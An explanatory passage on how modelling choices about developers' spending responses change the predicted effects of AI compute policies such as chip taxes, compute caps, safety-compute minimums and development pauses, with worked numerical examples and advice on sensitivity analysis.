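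### Taxes, caps, safety minimums and pauses

Policy comparisons depend more on the treatment than forecasts do, because a policy deliberately changes the conditions in which developers decide.

A chip tax works by raising the price of chips, so its effect depends almost entirely on how developers respond. Estimates of a 50 percent tax's effect after four years differ by a factor of more than three between the fixed-budget and reinvestment models. Models with a social planner have a different problem. A tax moves money from companies to the government, so a planner who counts everyone's consumption has no reason to buy fewer chips. Epoch AI suggests extending *GATE* to taxes and subsidies, but the modeller would have to make the planner act as if chips were more expensive, much as the model's research option makes the planner undervalue research.

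A compute cap directly limits how much developers can buy, so the models' results differ less while it applies. At the original price, a cap of 40 units in the fourth year leaves both developers with 40. If the cap no longer applies in the fifth year, the fixed-budget developer buys 160 units with its preset budget, while the reinvestment developer buys 80, or 120 if it saved the money it couldn't spend under the cap. While a cap applies, the main uncertainty is what developers do with the unspent money. They may hire more researchers or buy chips somewhere the cap doesn't apply, and a model needs to include those options before it can show whether the cap slows AI progress.

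Reinvestment can reverse the effect of a safety minimum. Suppose a government requires developers to use 25 percent of their compute for safety instead of 5 percent. If total compute follows a fixed path, safety always gets five times as much compute under the higher minimum. In the reinvestment model, suppose safety compute earns nothing and every other unit still earns 2 dollars. Total compute then grows by 50 percent a year under the higher minimum and by 90 percent under the lower one. By the fourth year, safety gets 8.4 units instead of 3.4, or only 2.5 times as much. From the eighth year, safety gets fewer units under the higher minimum than under the lower one.

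The policy may still reduce the danger by slowing progress, because by the eighth year the developer also has about 85 percent less compute for everything else. But a government that wanted more safety research in absolute terms would not get it. Investors who expect large future profits might cover the lost revenue, which would make the fixed path more accurate.

A simple spending rule can fail completely when a developer pauses. If the reinvestment developer stops using all its compute for a year, it earns nothing, spends nothing the next year and never recovers. A real developer has cash and investors, and would probably keep serving customers while it paused training. For a pause of a few months, a fixed compute path is more realistic, because developers have to pay for most of the capacity they have ordered.

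The effect of a longer pause depends on whether developers keep ordering chips. If a developer's compute keeps doubling every year, it comes out of a two-year pause with four times as much compute as it had at the start, and could make up some of the lost time quickly. If investors stop paying for new data centres, it may come out with less. The expected length of the pause affects chip orders from the beginning, so a two-year pause announced in advance could have quite different effects from a one-year pause that the government extends. When the pause applies to only one developer, the modeller also has to allow for its rivals' response.

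### Running the policy with the response off and on

A modeller can run the same model three times to measure how much a policy result depends on the treatment. The first run, the baseline, has no policy. The second adds the policy but holds each year's spending at its baseline value. The third keeps the same policy and lets spending respond.

In the two-model example, the developer gets 80 units in the fourth year at baseline. When the price rises, it gets 53.3 units with the response off and 15.8 with the response on. The higher price therefore directly removes 26.7 units, and the response removes another 37.5, nearly 60 percent of the total loss.

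It also helps to try an intermediate response. If spending falls by only half a percent for each percent of compute lost the year before, the developer gets 37.4 units. Readers who see 53.3, 37.4 and 15.8 together, rather than 15.8 alone, can tell how much the result depends on the strength of the response and decide which strength is most plausible.

The same procedure works for more complicated models. In *GATE*, the modeller could first apply the policy with the planner's spending held at its baseline path, then run the model again and let the planner choose new spending. Because the planner looks ahead, the modeller should also compare a policy announced years in advance with an unexpected one. In a model of competition, one run would hold rivals' choices at their baseline values and another would let rivals respond.

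If developers can respond in several ways, such as hiring, buying compute and reacting to rivals, the modeller should switch on each response separately and then all of them together. The separate effects may not add up to the combined effect. For instance, more compute makes hiring researchers more worthwhile.

Modellers should vary the strength of each response over a wide range. Cotra let readers change her main inputs, but her model still gave less than a 10 percent chance of timelines as short as today's median, according to Astral Codex Ten. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating the rates of improvement in compute prices and algorithms as fixed values. If Cotra had drawn them from distributions, the results would have shown more uncertainty and might have revealed how much they depended on algorithms.

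A policy recommendation is more credible if it holds whether the response is off or on. In the example, a higher chip price reduces compute at every strength of response, so a modeller can be confident about the direction of the effect but not its size. For the safety minimum, even the direction of the effect after eight years depends on whether lost revenue reduces spending on compute. Before recommending a minimum that would last that long, a modeller would need evidence about how investors react when a developer's revenue falls.
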